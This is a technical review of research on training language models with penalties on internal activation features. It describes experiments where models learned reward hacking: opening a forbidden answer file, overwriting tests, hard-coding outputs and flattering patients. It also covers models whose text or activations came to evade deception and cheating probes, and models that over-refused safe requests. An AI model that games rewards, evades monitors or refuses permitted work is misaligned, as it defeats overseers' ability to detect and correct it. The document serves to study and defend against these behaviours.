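The simplest way to choose the weight λ is to try several values. In their refusal experiments, Bhalla and colleagues tried weights of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 on their two smallest models, and the largest weight gave the best safety results on both. When they rewarded a playful tone, each increase in weight made the model more playful and lowered its benchmark scores roughly in proportion.

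The four-rollout example shows the trade-off in such a search. The honest solution ranks first once λ exceeds 0.05. Above 0.5, the failure outranks both hacks, which a trainer may well want. Above 0.725, the failure has a positive advantage, so training encourages failing as long as the reader's score stays low.

These thresholds apply to another task only if the units are the same. Standardising the scores within a group, as in the forbidden-file experiment, makes λ the amount of reward subtracted per standard deviation of feature score. The scores in the example already have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

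The reward has a scale too, and a trainer can set λ to a fixed multiple of the reward's standard deviation. In the example the standard deviation is 0.42, so a λ of 0.4 is close to one standard deviation. If the standard deviation is measured separately in each group, it is zero when every rollout in a group earns 1, even if some cheated. The penalty then vanishes in a case where the reward can't separate cheating from honest work. Averaging the standard deviation over many groups prevents this.

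Some training rules, such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) in its usual form, divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. This causes a related problem when all the original rewards in a group are equal. The shaped rewards then differ only through the penalty λs, and the division cancels λ, so a tiny penalty weight has the same effect as a large one.

Another approach is to choose how much of the feature to tolerate and determine the penalty's weight during training. Fel and colleagues describe the penalty as a relaxed form of a constraint. The trainer wants the best task performance while keeping the measured violation at or below ε, and adding λ times the violation to the loss approximates this. They note that a finite λ may not enforce the limit exactly. In the earlier illustration, for example, the ideal policy still cheated in 3% of rollouts.

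Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compared a fixed penalty weight with a learned one. They first trained a separate network to reconstruct the reward behind the behaviour of each reward-trained language model, then used a sparse autoencoder to split the reconstructed reward into features. They used a small set of known reward hacks to find the features that contributed unusually much to the reward on those examples, and so divided the reward into a clean part and a hacking part. The features came from the reward network's activations rather than the policy's, but the method still has to set how heavily to penalise them.

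One of their methods trained on the clean part alone, which amounts to subtracting the hacking part once. A second subtracted a further fixed multiple η of it. A third set a ceiling ε on the average hacking part, typically 10 to 20% of its original level, and adjusted the multiple during training:

η ← max( 0, η + α · (average hacking part − ε) ).

α sets how fast η adjusts. If α is 0.5, the ceiling is 0.2 and the current average is 0.6, η rises by 0.2. When the average drops below the ceiling, η falls.

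In one test, the original model refused 23.4% of harmless requests. Dropping the hacking part of the reward reduced this to 10.8%, while adding a penalty reduced it to 8.2% with a fixed weight and 8.8% with a learned weight. In another test, where the researchers knew the true reward, the gap between the training reward and the true reward fell from 1.86 to 0.62 when they dropped the hacking part, 0.41 with the fixed weight and 0.45 with the learned weight. Penalising the features therefore worked better than just no longer rewarding them. The learned weight did about as well as the fixed one, so its main benefit is that researchers don't have to tune η, although they still have to choose ε.

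Beigi and colleagues say that the constraint guarantees that hacking will be below the ceiling at convergence, but this guarantee covers only the measured average. If the policy moves to a hack that the features don't capture, the average falls and the adjustment weakens the penalty.

### Other ways to keep a feature from being learned

Filtering, prompting and interventions on activations can also stop a model from learning a feature during training. Bhalla and colleagues argue that several of these methods make the same correction at different points in the pipeline.

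Data filtering uses the reader to choose which training data to remove. For refusals, Bhalla and colleagues ranked the preference pairs by how much more the rejected response resembled a refusal than the preferred one did, and dropped the top few per cent. Dropping a pair also removes anything else the model would have learned from it. Filtering can also remove single tokens or passages, which works best when the feature is confined to a few identifiable words. Filtering can only remove a signal that is already in the data, whereas a reward term can also train the model against the feature.

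Inoculation prompting needs no reader. For the trait of mentioning goblins, the added instruction asked for the word three to six times as a metaphor for problems. The starting model's probabilities supply the score:

A(y) = log π₀(y | x, instruction) − log π₀(y | x).

The value is high for a response full of goblins, because the instruction makes such a response much more likely. The DPO loss uses the difference in A between the two responses in place of the difference in s. The strength of the correction depends on how the instruction's wording affects the model, so the trainer can't set it as directly as a penalty weight.

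Steering towards a feature during training is also called preventative steering. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2025 in their work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. A(y) is now the change in log-probability that the steering causes, and the steering strength is adjustable. The argument that steering and prompting are equivalent relies on earlier work by Bigelow and colleagues, who found that each adds a roughly separate amount to the log-odds of the concept in the model's predictions. This holds only while the steering is mild enough to change the output probabilities predictably.

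Concept ablation, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the feature from the activations during fine-tuning, whereas steering adds it. For one direction v of length 1, ablation replaces each activation z with z − (v · z)v. The rest of the network then receives nothing along v, so training can't teach it to use that direction. Ablation can't strengthen a wanted feature, so it has no equivalent of a negative λ. Bhalla and colleagues discuss ablation but didn't include it in their experiments.

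In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found that filtering and reward shaping disturbed the standard training set-up least.

### Traits planted in the training data

To plant their artificial traits, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote about 87,000 responses in the supervised fine-tuning data and replaced 13,680 preference pairs. In each new pair, the preferred response showed the trait and the rejected one answered the same prompt neutrally. The traits were cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding any position on contested questions, and the goblins.

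For each trait, the reader was a difference of means at layer 16, built from a separate set of synthetic responses. The score was the reader's maximum over the response's tokens. On 200 unseen prompts, these readers had AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00. The penalty weight was 2 for cheerfulness and 4 for every other trait.

Planting the traits worked. The poisoned goblin model, for example, mentioned goblins in half of its answers to a suite of reasoning tasks. When asked to explain the lung disease sarcoidosis to a five-year-old, the uncorrected model described sneaky goblins making clumps in the lungs. After reward shaping, it described clumps of cells instead. The overconfident model called polar bears' ability to survive the cold absolutely unparalleled, and the corrected one listed their fur, fat and behaviour.

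The corrections applied only to preference training, after supervised fine-tuning had already taught the model the trait. A penalty that only cancelled the incentive from preference training would have left the trait at that level, so the penalty had to be strong enough to reduce it to the level of a clean model. This may partly explain the large weights.

This was a favourable test for the method. The researchers knew which trait to look for, and the same language model wrote both the planted responses and the examples for the readers. The planted pairs also nearly satisfied the independence assumption, because the two responses differed mainly in the trait.

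### Weakened safeguards

Another experiment concerned a naturally occurring flaw in Dolci, a public collection of post-training data with about 260,000 preference pairs. Bhalla and colleagues found that in some of these pairs, the preferred response complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses. Models gave harmful answers more often after training on them.

The researchers wanted to strengthen refusals, so they used a negative λ, which rewarded the feature. They read the feature using the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts, taken at the last token of the prompt. The score was again the maximum over the response's tokens. They trained three models, with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, on Dolci, and a fourth, with 70 billion, on the Tulu 3 preference mixture, which has 337,000 pairs.

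In the table, the first number in each cell is the average percentage of harmful responses on several safety benchmarks. The second is the percentage of safe requests that the model answered, so a low value means it refused too often. The columns for the corrections show results for the best setting the researchers found for each.

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Steering | Filtering | Reward shaping |
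|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 / 89 | 21.7 / 99 | 5.9 / 82 | 15.6 / 96 | 4.0 / 84 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0 / 90 | 13.2 / 98 | 9.4 / 92 | 5.8 / 93 | 1.4 / 80 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0 / 90 | 14.3 / 100 | 11.6 / 100 | 5.1 / 98 | 3.4 / 96 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4 / 88 | 19.7 / 98 | 17.9 / 98 | 5.0 / 94 | 0.3 / 86 |

Reward shaping gave the lowest rate of harmful responses on every model, well below the rate before preference training. It also kept most or all of the improvement in general ability. Average accuracy on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks ranged from 0.9 points lower to 1.1 points higher than with ordinary DPO.

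Bhalla and colleagues conclude that reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests while keeping refusals of harmless ones low, but the figures for harmless requests only partly support this. After reward shaping, three of the four models answered fewer harmless requests than before preference training, and all four answered fewer than after ordinary DPO. Filtering led to more harmful responses than reward shaping but fewer refusals of harmless requests. The over-refusal is expected, because the offset favours whichever response looks more like a refusal, whether or not the request is harmful. A smaller weight would reduce refusals of both harmless and harmful requests.

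The researchers also compared the methods less thoroughly on the larger models. They tried several settings of each method on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, but only one of each on the 32-billion model and hardly more on the 70-billion one. The results for the larger models therefore support the claim that reward shaping can work at that size more strongly than the claim that it beats the alternatives.

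Inoculation prompting is missing from the table because it gave no consistent improvement. The results of steering depended heavily on how the researchers applied it. At first they steered the preferred response away from refusal, so that the model would have to compensate by learning to refuse more strongly. After this training, the refusal direction had less influence on the model's behaviour. They then steered the rejected response towards refusal, so that the steering would account for the refusals that the data taught the model to avoid. On the 70-billion-parameter model, this reduced harmful responses to 8.8%, compared with 17.9% for the first version, while the model still answered 99% of safe requests.

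## Whether gradients pass through the score

The shaped reward r − λs treats the feature score s as a number attached to a finished response. But when s is computed from the policy's own activations, it depends on the policy's weights, so a trainer can also differentiate it. Training can then lower the penalty either by making high-scoring responses rarer or by changing the activations so that the same response scores lower. The second way may leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

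### The two terms of the gradient

Let θ stand for the policy's weights, π(y) for the probability of response y to a given prompt, and s(y) for its feature score. Leaving out the penalty weight, the expected penalty is

Ω(θ) = Σ π(y) s(y).

Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two sums. Because ∇π = π ∇log π, they become

∇Ω = E[ s(y) ∇log π(y) ] + E[ ∇s(y) ],

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the weights and E is the average over responses sampled from the policy.

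In the first term, ∇log π(y) is the direction of weight change that makes response y more likely. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so this term pushes hardest against the highest-scoring responses. The second term holds the response fixed and measures how its score changes with the weights. Moving against this second gradient lowers the reader's output for the same words.

The split also occurs outside activation readers. Schulman and colleagues proved it in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) for any computation that mixes random sampling with differentiable steps. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) describes the first term as reinforcing samples that happened to have a low cost, and the second as the direct influence of the weights on the cost.

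An invented example shows why the second term is risky. A policy cheats with probability p, and the reader's score is m for a cheating response and 0 for an honest one. Cheating earns 0.5 more reward than honesty, and λ is 0.4. If m starts at 2, the penalty for cheating is 0.8, which is more than the extra reward, so the first term lowers p. But the second term lowers m, and once m drops below 1.25, the penalty is less than 0.5 and training raises p again. If p starts at 50% and m has the same learning rate as the log-odds of cheating, p only falls to about 46% before it climbs towards 100%. With m held at 2, p falls towards zero. In a real network the same weights affect both p and m, so the two effects are harder to separate.

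### What a policy gradient leaves out

A score is attached if training differentiates through the reader into the activations, and detached if it enters training only as a fixed number. Ordinary policy gradients use detached scores. For a group of rollouts y₁, …, yₙ, the update is proportional to

Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ), with Aᵢ = (rᵢ − λsᵢ) − average of (r − λs).

The score appears only in the advantage Aᵢ, which is a number. The derivative acts on the log-probability of the sampled tokens, which doesn't include the penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) make this argument in an appendix to *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study of language models trained against deception probes. The argument holds for any policy-gradient method whose reward is a single number, including the methods developers now commonly use on language models.

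When the score is detached, the penalty changes how strongly training reinforces each rollout, but it adds no gradient towards producing the same rollout with different activations. If every rollout in a group has the same high score, the detached penalty cancels out, whereas gradients through an attached score would still push all the scores down.

This result covers only the direct pressure of a single update. An update makes some tokens more likely by changing the weights, which also changes the activations. After many updates, the same response may score differently even though no gradient passed through the reader. Taufeeque and colleagues saw such drift in ordinary reward-based training with no penalty.

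A penalty may also favour some kinds of drift over others. If one way of cheating comes with activations that the penalty misses, its rollouts receive higher rewards and become more common. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) rewarded models for harmful answers that escaped a probe, without passing gradients through the probe. When they ran identical text through the original and trained models, about 30% of the evasion remained, so that part came from changed activations. Their setup is a much harsher test than a penalty that an honest response can also avoid, because it made evasion the goal.

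The rest of the evasion came from the text, and the argument about gradients does not rule out that kind of evasion. The first term rewards any wording that scores low, whether or not the underlying behaviour has improved.

### Three places to read the score

With an attached score on the current policy, training can lower the penalty by changing the text, the activations, or both, so the score of a given response can change during training. A trainer can refit the reader as training proceeds so that the penalty keeps tracking the feature as it moves, but gradients from the penalty still act directly on the activations.

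When the score is computed from the current policy's activations but detached, the penalty trains the model only to change which responses it samples. The score of a fixed response can still drift, because the activations change as the network trains. The update also omits the part of the expected penalty's gradient that comes from the score's dependence on the model's weights.

The third option is to give the policy's text to a frozen model and read that model's activations instead. Each response's score then stays constant throughout training, so the second term is exactly zero and training can change the score only by changing what the policy writes. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Features as Rewards*, where probes grade a model's attempts to correct its own hallucinations. To discourage text whose only merit was a high probe score, they multiplied the probe reward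 by another language model's ratings of legibility and substance.

A drawback of the frozen model is that it processes only the text. If the policy learns during training that a claim is false and then asserts it, a copy frozen before training may show no sign of the lie in its activations. The set-up therefore loses some of the benefit of looking inside the policy, and is closer to an ordinary reward model that scores finished text.

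Fel and colleagues found that all three set-ups suppressed cheating in the forbidden-file task, although the attached score damaged the original probe far more. That task also rewarded correct answers. Their harmlessness experiment is a harder test because the feature score is the entire reward.

### Training directly through a probe

The harmlessness experiment builds on *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon and colleagues, 2026), which used an attached score as its only alignment signal. That paper started with two models that comply with most harmful requests. Mistral 7B Instruct had no training to refuse, and Llama 3 8B Instruct had undergone "abliteration", a procedure that removes the activation direction behind refusals.

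They fitted probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers. At each of 50 training steps, the model answered a batch of prompts, and the loss for each token was

max(0, 1 + z),

where z is the probe's score at layer 19, positive for harmful text. The loss disappears once the score is −1 or lower, so it puts no further pressure on tokens that already look safe. A KL term kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

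Fel and colleagues describe this method as keeping both terms of the gradient, but the loss as Libon and colleagues write it gives only the second term. The model has already produced the answer, and nothing in the loss raises or lowers the probability of that answer according to its score. Behaviour changes because later layers compute the next token from the altered activations.

Behaviour improved only when the probe was refitted. With a fixed probe, the loss fell to zero, but the average harmfulness score from StrongREJECT, an automated grader with a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40. The activations for harmful and benign answers had shifted together to the safe side of the probe's boundary, though they were still easy to tell apart with a different threshold.

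When the researchers updated the probe after every step, harmfulness fell sharply. On ClearHarm, 40 harmful requests kept out of training, a single linear probe reduced the harmfulness score from 0.73 to 0.06 on Mistral and from 0.76 to 0.22 on Llama. A set of 16 nonlinear probes reduced it to 0.01 on Mistral and 0.05 on Llama. With the nonlinear probes, harmfulness also stayed low when an attacker wrote the opening words of a compliant answer, a technique called prefilling. Llama scored 0.07 under this attack, compared with 0.59 for the standard Llama that had kept its ordinary safety training.

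However, at most 1% of the trained models' responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb" dish of chicken fajitas. Other answers looked compliant but contained nothing usable, and many, especially from Mistral, broke down into repetition or fragments. The loss specifies what the activations should not look like, but it doesn't define a good answer.

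The same method did better on honesty. Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, avoided contradicting its stated beliefs under pressure in 47% of cases before training, 63% after training with a single linear probe, and 75% after training with a set of them. Its answers stayed coherent and typically challenged a false premise or admitted something the original model had concealed.

The improvement in harmlessness was also fragile. Fine-tuning one of the Llama models on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations raised its harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard Llama stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning.

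To monitor the trained models, Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes to them. These reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness (0.88 and 0.89 before training) and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty. The results show that the information is still in the activations, but not whether a probe fitted before training would still work.

### The harmlessness experiment

Fel and colleagues tested the original monitor, comparing the attached, refitted probe with detached rewards on the same two models, with the same training data and KL term. For the rewards, they used a difference of means between harmful and safe answers. They computed it either on the current policy, refitting it after each update, or on a frozen copy of the starting model.

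The detached methods give each token a penalty for the harm that follows it:

Gₜ = Σₖ γᵏ zₜ₊ₖ,

where zₜ₊ₖ is the reader's score k tokens later. The discount γ sets how far back the blame reaches, roughly 1/(1 − γ) tokens. Short reaches of 1 to 10 tokens worked best. A reach of 100 tokens spread the blame over the whole opening of the answer, and typical harmfulness under prefilling rose from between 0.05 and 0.12 at the shortest reaches to between 0.33 and 0.47.

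The researchers added two baselines that learn from StrongREJECT's ratings of the text. One used DPO on pairs of more and less harmful answers. The other used RAFT, which repeatedly trains the model to imitate the least harmful of several sampled answers. For each method, they chose the checkpoint with the lowest harmfulness on the JailbreakBench benchmark among those that kept at least 95% of the original model's general ability and answered at least 80% of a set of safe prompts.

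The table shows results on requests that were not used to make this choice. Each cell gives the result for Mistral first, then Llama. The safe prompts come from XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones.

| Method | Harmfulness | Harmfulness with prefilling | Safe prompts answered | AUROC of original monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 91% / 89% | 0.87 / 0.87 |
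| DPO | 0.38 / 0.52 | 0.62 / 0.42 | 91% / 90% | 0.86 / 0.87 |
| RAFT | 0.24 / 0.69 | 0.75 / 0.61 | 86% / 84% | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Attached probe, current policy | 0.21 / 0.30 | 0.22 / 0.26 | 91% / 86% | 0.64 / 0.52 |
| Detached score, current policy | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.07 / 0.03 | 72% / 73% | 0.84 / 0.85 |
| Detached score, frozen model | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.02 / 0.03 | 67% / 81% | 0.84 / 0.85 |

On JailbreakBench, the frozen-model reward reduced harmfulness from about 0.70 to 0.01 on both models, while the attached probe reduced it to 0.16 and 0.19. The frozen-model reward also led to more refusals. On the safe prompts used to choose checkpoints, Mistral refused 20% and Llama 14%, compared with 2% and 10% with the attached probe. Three of the four detached checkpoints are exactly at the 80% limit, which suggests that checkpoint selection gave up as many safe answers as the rule allowed. On the unseen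 safe prompts in the table, Mistral fell well below that limit.

If training continues, the attached probe also leads to a refusal problem. At update 50, the model's harmfulness was down to between 0.05 and 0.07, but it answered only 36 to 52% of safe prompts. Libon and colleagues had reported refusals on at most 6% of safe prompts. They measured this at checkpoints chosen to preserve general ability, which probably explains much of the gap. They also counted refusals instead of answers, so a broken reply to a safe prompt might not have counted against the model.

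The effect on the original monitor, the probe from before training, is easier to interpret. Fel and colleagues ran the same 1,000 answers through each checkpoint and applied this probe, so any loss of accuracy had to come from changed activations. With an attached score, the original monitor's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not the researchers refitted the training probe. A new linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. When the same kind of training probe served as a detached reward, the original monitor's AUROC was still 0.84 to 0.86.

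Another control isolates the effect of the direct gradient. The researchers started with a loss that a frozen model computes from the policy's token probabilities, so no gradient reaches the policy's activations through anything that reads them directly. They then added the original probe's hinge loss on those activations. On Mistral, the original monitor's AUROC was 0.82 without the added loss and 0.67 with it. On Llama, the two figures were 0.84 and 0.74. The forbidden-file result points the same way, so there is good evidence that the damage to the original monitor comes from passing gradients through the score.

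A change in the feature's direction is a poorer explanation. On Mistral, the difference-of-means direction for harmfulness rotated by up to 62 degrees under the attached probe. It also rotated by about 50 degrees under the frozen-model reward, yet the original monitor kept an AUROC of 0.84 there.

The evidence that detaching the score makes models less harmful is weaker, because the main comparison also changes the reader. With the frozen model and a difference-of-means reader, harmfulness under prefilling on JailbreakBench was 0.04 on Mistral and 0.02 on Llama. When the researchers kept the frozen model but used other readers, harmfulness was between 0.31 and 0.44. Much of the reduction in harmfulness therefore comes from the choice of reader. The detached methods also had more settings to tune, including the discount and the number of samples per prompt, which gave them more chances to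 find a good checkpoint.

All of these results come from one random seed per setting. The general pattern appears on both models and across a range of penalty strengths, so it is probably not due to chance, but the small differences in the table could easily change with another seed. The comparison between the current policy and the frozen model is particularly uncertain, because the two detached rows are almost the same except on the safe prompts, where one does better on Mistral and the other on Llama.

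### What happens after longer training

The researchers then continued training beyond 50 updates, to 400 on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama. With the frozen-model reward, the harm and monitoring results still looked excellent. Harmfulness stayed at 0.01, and the original monitor had an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.86 on Llama.

The answers had become useless moralising monologues or strings of refusal phrases that ran to the 256-token limit, and the models answered only 40% and 58% of safe prompts. When asked for a defamatory article about a president, Mistral replied that it was "not a lawyer" and condemned illegal activities. Llama produced a chain of half-sentences about legal advice and ethical conduct. Such text scores as harmless because it contains nothing harmful, and a reward based only on a harmfulness score gives no credit for answering the question.

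The attached probe gave worse results on both measures. The model's text degenerated into repeated letters and phrases, and on Mistral the original monitor's AUROC fell to 0.30 after 400 updates, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Training also inflated the activations until many tokens exceeded a size limit above which the researchers excluded them from the loss. The loss was therefore low partly because the probe no longer penalised those tokens.

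Freezing the model that computes the score prevents training from changing the activations a given text produces, but training can still search for text that scores well. Fel and colleagues conclude that the trainer has to limit this search, for instance with a KL penalty or a length constraint. The runs that degenerated already included the KL term from the original experiment, so the limit has to be strong enough for how long the model is trained.

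## Experiments on reward hacking and deception

Penalising an internal feature almost completely stopped a model from cheating in the forbidden-file task. On programming problems, a similar penalty worked in one set of experiments but mostly failed in a larger set. In a student project that used a probe's score as the entire reward, the model became worse at its task.

### The forbidden file and a transfer to chess

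Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on the forbidden-file task with GRPO, and repeated each setting with three random seeds. They tracked the peek rate, which is the share of rollouts that open the forbidden file, and the honest solve rate, which is the share that reach the target without opening it. They read the feature at layer 19 and set the penalty weight for each group of 32 rollouts to

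λ = 0.4 · min( 1, σ / σ₀ ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the original rewards in the group and σ₀ is its value at the start of training. The weight shrinks to zero when all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, but in that case the original reward doesn't favour peeking either.

Without a penalty, the peek rate rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and the honest solve rate fell to zero. The penalty was tested with three kinds of score: a detached score from the current policy, an attached one, and a score from a frozen model that read the policy's text. Each version nearly eliminated peeking within about ten updates, and by the end of training the models solved 96 to 98% of the problems honestly. The frozen model was Qwen3.6-35B, which is much larger than the policy, so that version differed from the others in model size as well as in freezing.

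As a baseline, the researchers subtracted a score along a random direction, and peeking rose just as it did without a penalty. The penalty therefore works because of what its direction measures, not because it adds noise to the reward. In a second baseline, filtering, they removed every rollout that opened the file and then computed advantages from the rest. This prevented cheating in only one of three seeds. Filtering probably failed in the others because it does not discourage cheating, so peeking can still become more common if training strengthens something that tends to accompany it.

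To test the monitors, the researchers ran the same held-out rollouts of the starting model through checkpoints of the trained models. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a probe's accuracy on prohibited and permitted file calls, so 50% is chance. By update 150, the original probe's accuracy had fallen from 98% to 57% with an attached score, but only to 87–90% with the other versions. A refitted linear probe reached 97–98% at every checkpoint. Because the text is fixed, this test can't show whether the original probe would catch new forms of cheating. The penalised models also hardly cheated.

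The models then attempted 512 chess puzzles, without any training on chess. Each puzzle came with a forbidden file that contained the best move. The starting model peeked at this file in 30% of episodes and solved 26% honestly. Training on the number task without a penalty raised peeking to 99% and reduced honest solutions to 1%. Every model trained with the penalty peeked in at most 0.4% of episodes. Models penalised through their own activations solved 48 to 60% of the puzzles honestly, and those penalised through the frozen model solved 71%. Even if the starting model had honestly solved every puzzle on which it peeked, it would have reached only 56%, so this training must also have improved honest play.

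The chess task closely resembles the number task, since both put the answer in a file that the model is forbidden to open. The transfer is therefore weaker evidence about kinds of cheating that look different.

The number task also favours the method because an honest first attempt can earn as much reward as peeking. The penalty only had to make the model choose one of two equally rewarded strategies over the other.

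### Overwritten tests in a coding environment

On hard programming problems, cheating earns more reward than honest work because honest solutions often fail. *Steering RL Training* (2025), a project from the MATS research training programme, built a benchmark with this incentive, using Qwen3-4B and 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. A correct solution earned 3 points, and the right format earned another 0.5. The prompt included the name of the function that would test the solution, and a loophole in the environment let the model replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name.

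The starting model cheated or tried to cheat in this way in 0.09% of responses. Without an intervention, the model learned to cheat in every run within about 80 to 100 training steps. The trained models cheated on 79% of test attempts, and in another 14% they solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests.

To detect cheating, the researchers fitted a logistic probe to the starting model's layer 34 activations on responses from models that had already learned to cheat. The examples covered three loopholes and used varying names for the test function, so the probe couldn't rely on one name. The probe had an AUROC of 0.99, and the researchers chose a threshold that flagged 5% of non-cheating responses. During training, each flagged response lost 3 points, which cancelled the reward for correctness. The probe's score was detached, so no gradients flowed through it.

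The researchers compared the probe with artificial monitors made by randomly reversing the true label in a fixed share of cases. With the probe penalty, none of the three runs learned to cheat, and each produced at most 3 cheating responses out of about 51,000. With an artificial monitor that was 90% accurate, one of three runs learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate after training was 15%. The probe seemed to outperform this monitor even though it was only 80% accurate during training.

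The two accuracies are not really comparable. When a run contains only three cheating responses, accuracy depends almost entirely on the other responses. An accuracy of 80% therefore means that the probe wrongly flagged about a fifth of the non-cheating responses. It does not show what share of the cheating the probe would catch, which may have been close to 100%. The researchers suggest that the probe was detecting precursors of cheating, which would also explain some of the false alarms, but they say this needs further work.

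The failure of the 90% monitor has a simpler explanation. A successful cheat earned 3.5 points, or 0.5 after the penalty. Because 10% of cheats escaped the monitor, cheating earned an average of

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.5, so cheating was still the better choice on problems too hard for the model. For cheating to earn less than a wrong answer on this task, the penalty has to exceed 3/q, where q is the share of cheats the monitor catches. For this monitor, that is about 3.3. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for cheating to −0.1. However, a larger penalty also lowers the reward for honest solutions that the monitor flags by mistake.

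With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept cheating at about 0%, and the models solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. The researchers also tested screening, which drops flagged responses from the update instead of penalising them. Even with a perfect monitor, screening let cheating rise to 0.9%, because the model kept replacing the tests in responses that were otherwise correct. Filtering failed in a similar way in the forbidden-file task.

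When the researchers used the probe for screening, the model learned to cheat in one of three runs. In that run, the probe eventually flagged more than half of all responses, so the model learned mostly from the few cheats the probe missed.

There were some signs that models evaded the monitors. In runs where the model learned to cheat, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training, while in the other runs it changed little or rose. This comparison rests on a handful of runs. Accuracy can also fall without evasion, because if a monitor is worse at recognising cheating than honest work, it becomes less accurate as cheating becomes more common.

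Three runs are too few to show that the probe penalty works reliably. Even if it failed half the time, three runs in a row would still succeed one time in eight.

### The same loophole with ten seeds

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied the same model and loophole again, with ten seeds per setting and 400 training steps instead of 200. They trained their main probe on other reward hacking datasets, not on examples of this loophole, which is closer to the situation of a developer who doesn't know in advance which loophole a model will find.

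Most runs with this probe penalty still learned to cheat, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the starting model. Artificial monitors with accuracies of 70% and 90% did as well as the probe or better, although the probe had been at least as accurate before training. This ranking is the reverse of the one in *Steering RL Training*.

Wong and colleagues attribute this to the pattern of errors. An artificial monitor errs at random, so no kind of cheating is safer than another. A real probe consistently misses some kinds, and training reinforces those, as in the four-rollout example earlier.

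The researchers tracked this process by applying the probe to each response twice, once with the starting model's activations and once with those of the model in training. At first, the models learned to cheat in ways that the probe would have missed in the starting model too. Cheating was already common when the same responses began to score lower with the activations of the model in training than with the starting model's. The difference between the two scores is called representation drift.

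Wong and colleagues also built a probe from the cheating responses of their first three unmonitored runs and used it as a penalty. In new runs with the same three seeds, which mainly determine the order of the training problems, the model never learned to cheat and the average drift was 0.00. With seven other seeds, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the drift was −0.32 on a probe scale from 0 to 1, compared with −0.24 for the original probe. A low cheating rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe is still accurate. The approach is also expensive because the model must first learn to cheat several times, and they doubt that developers could afford to repeat large training runs with the same seeds.

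They present the drift as evidence that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to teach a model to change its activations. This is compatible with the policy-gradient argument in the previous section, which rules out only direct pressure on the activations. Two comparisons suggest that the penalty contributed. Drift was somewhat larger when the penalty made up more of the reward, although the correlation was weak (r = −0.24). Runs screened with a probe showed no drift, even though some of them learned to cheat, so cheating alone doesn't seem to explain the drift.

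Runs were much less likely to end in cheating when the average penalty in the first 20 steps was larger relative to the rest of the reward (r = −0.65). Small or infrequent penalties didn't prevent cheating. But when the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and weighted at twice the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. The penalty has to be large enough to prevent cheating, but not so large that the model learns mainly from it.

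Easier problems also reduced cheating. All unmonitored runs learned to cheat on the standard problem set, where the starting model solved 20% of problems. On an easier set, where it solved 49%, only 60% of unmonitored runs learned to cheat, and cheating took hold about 70 steps later. This supports the idea that models cheat less when honest solutions earn more reward.

Wong and colleagues then tried to apply these lessons to two other tasks. In the first, the model answered medical questions in which the patient suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time. The correct diagnosis earned 1 point, but agreeing with a wrong suggestion earned 0.5, and the model learned to flatter the patient. A penalty based on the first probe made no difference. The researchers then lowered the probe's threshold so that it flagged more responses, replaced some hard questions with easier ones, and switched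 from a penalty to screening. Together these changes reduced flattery by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, while performance fell by 1.2 points.

The second task was to write short biographies, with rewards for detail, accuracy and quality. The model learned to invent facts because the reward gained for detail outweighed the reward lost for accuracy. The same changes to the probe reduced this cheating by only 9 points. The weak point in this case was the probe itself, which caught 68% of the cheating in its own training data but only about 30% of the cheating that emerged while the model was being trained. Using a strong language model to judge the text, with a low threshold and easier tasks, eliminated the cheating.

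### Deception probes and hard-coded answers

*The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque and colleagues, tested probes for deception in general rather than for a particular loophole. The models worked on programming problems and could pass the tests by writing the expected outputs directly into the code. Such a program looks like a solution but fails on any other input. The researchers penalised responses that the probe rated as deceptive.

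Some of the resulting models were honest and wrote real solutions. Others learned what the researchers call an obfuscated policy, in which they still cheated but produced text that the probe did not flag. A third group had obfuscated activations. These models wrote deceptive text, but their activations had changed so that the probe no longer detected the deception.

Honest policies became more likely when both the KL penalty (β) and the weight on the feature penalty (λ) were high, and this did not reduce task performance. The formula for the ideal policy helps explain why both matter: it multiplies the starting odds of a cheating response against an honest one by exp((Δr − λΔs)/β), where Δr is the extra reward for cheating and Δs is the difference in feature score. If the probe misses a kind of cheating, Δs is zero, so λ has no effect and only a high β can limit that cheating.

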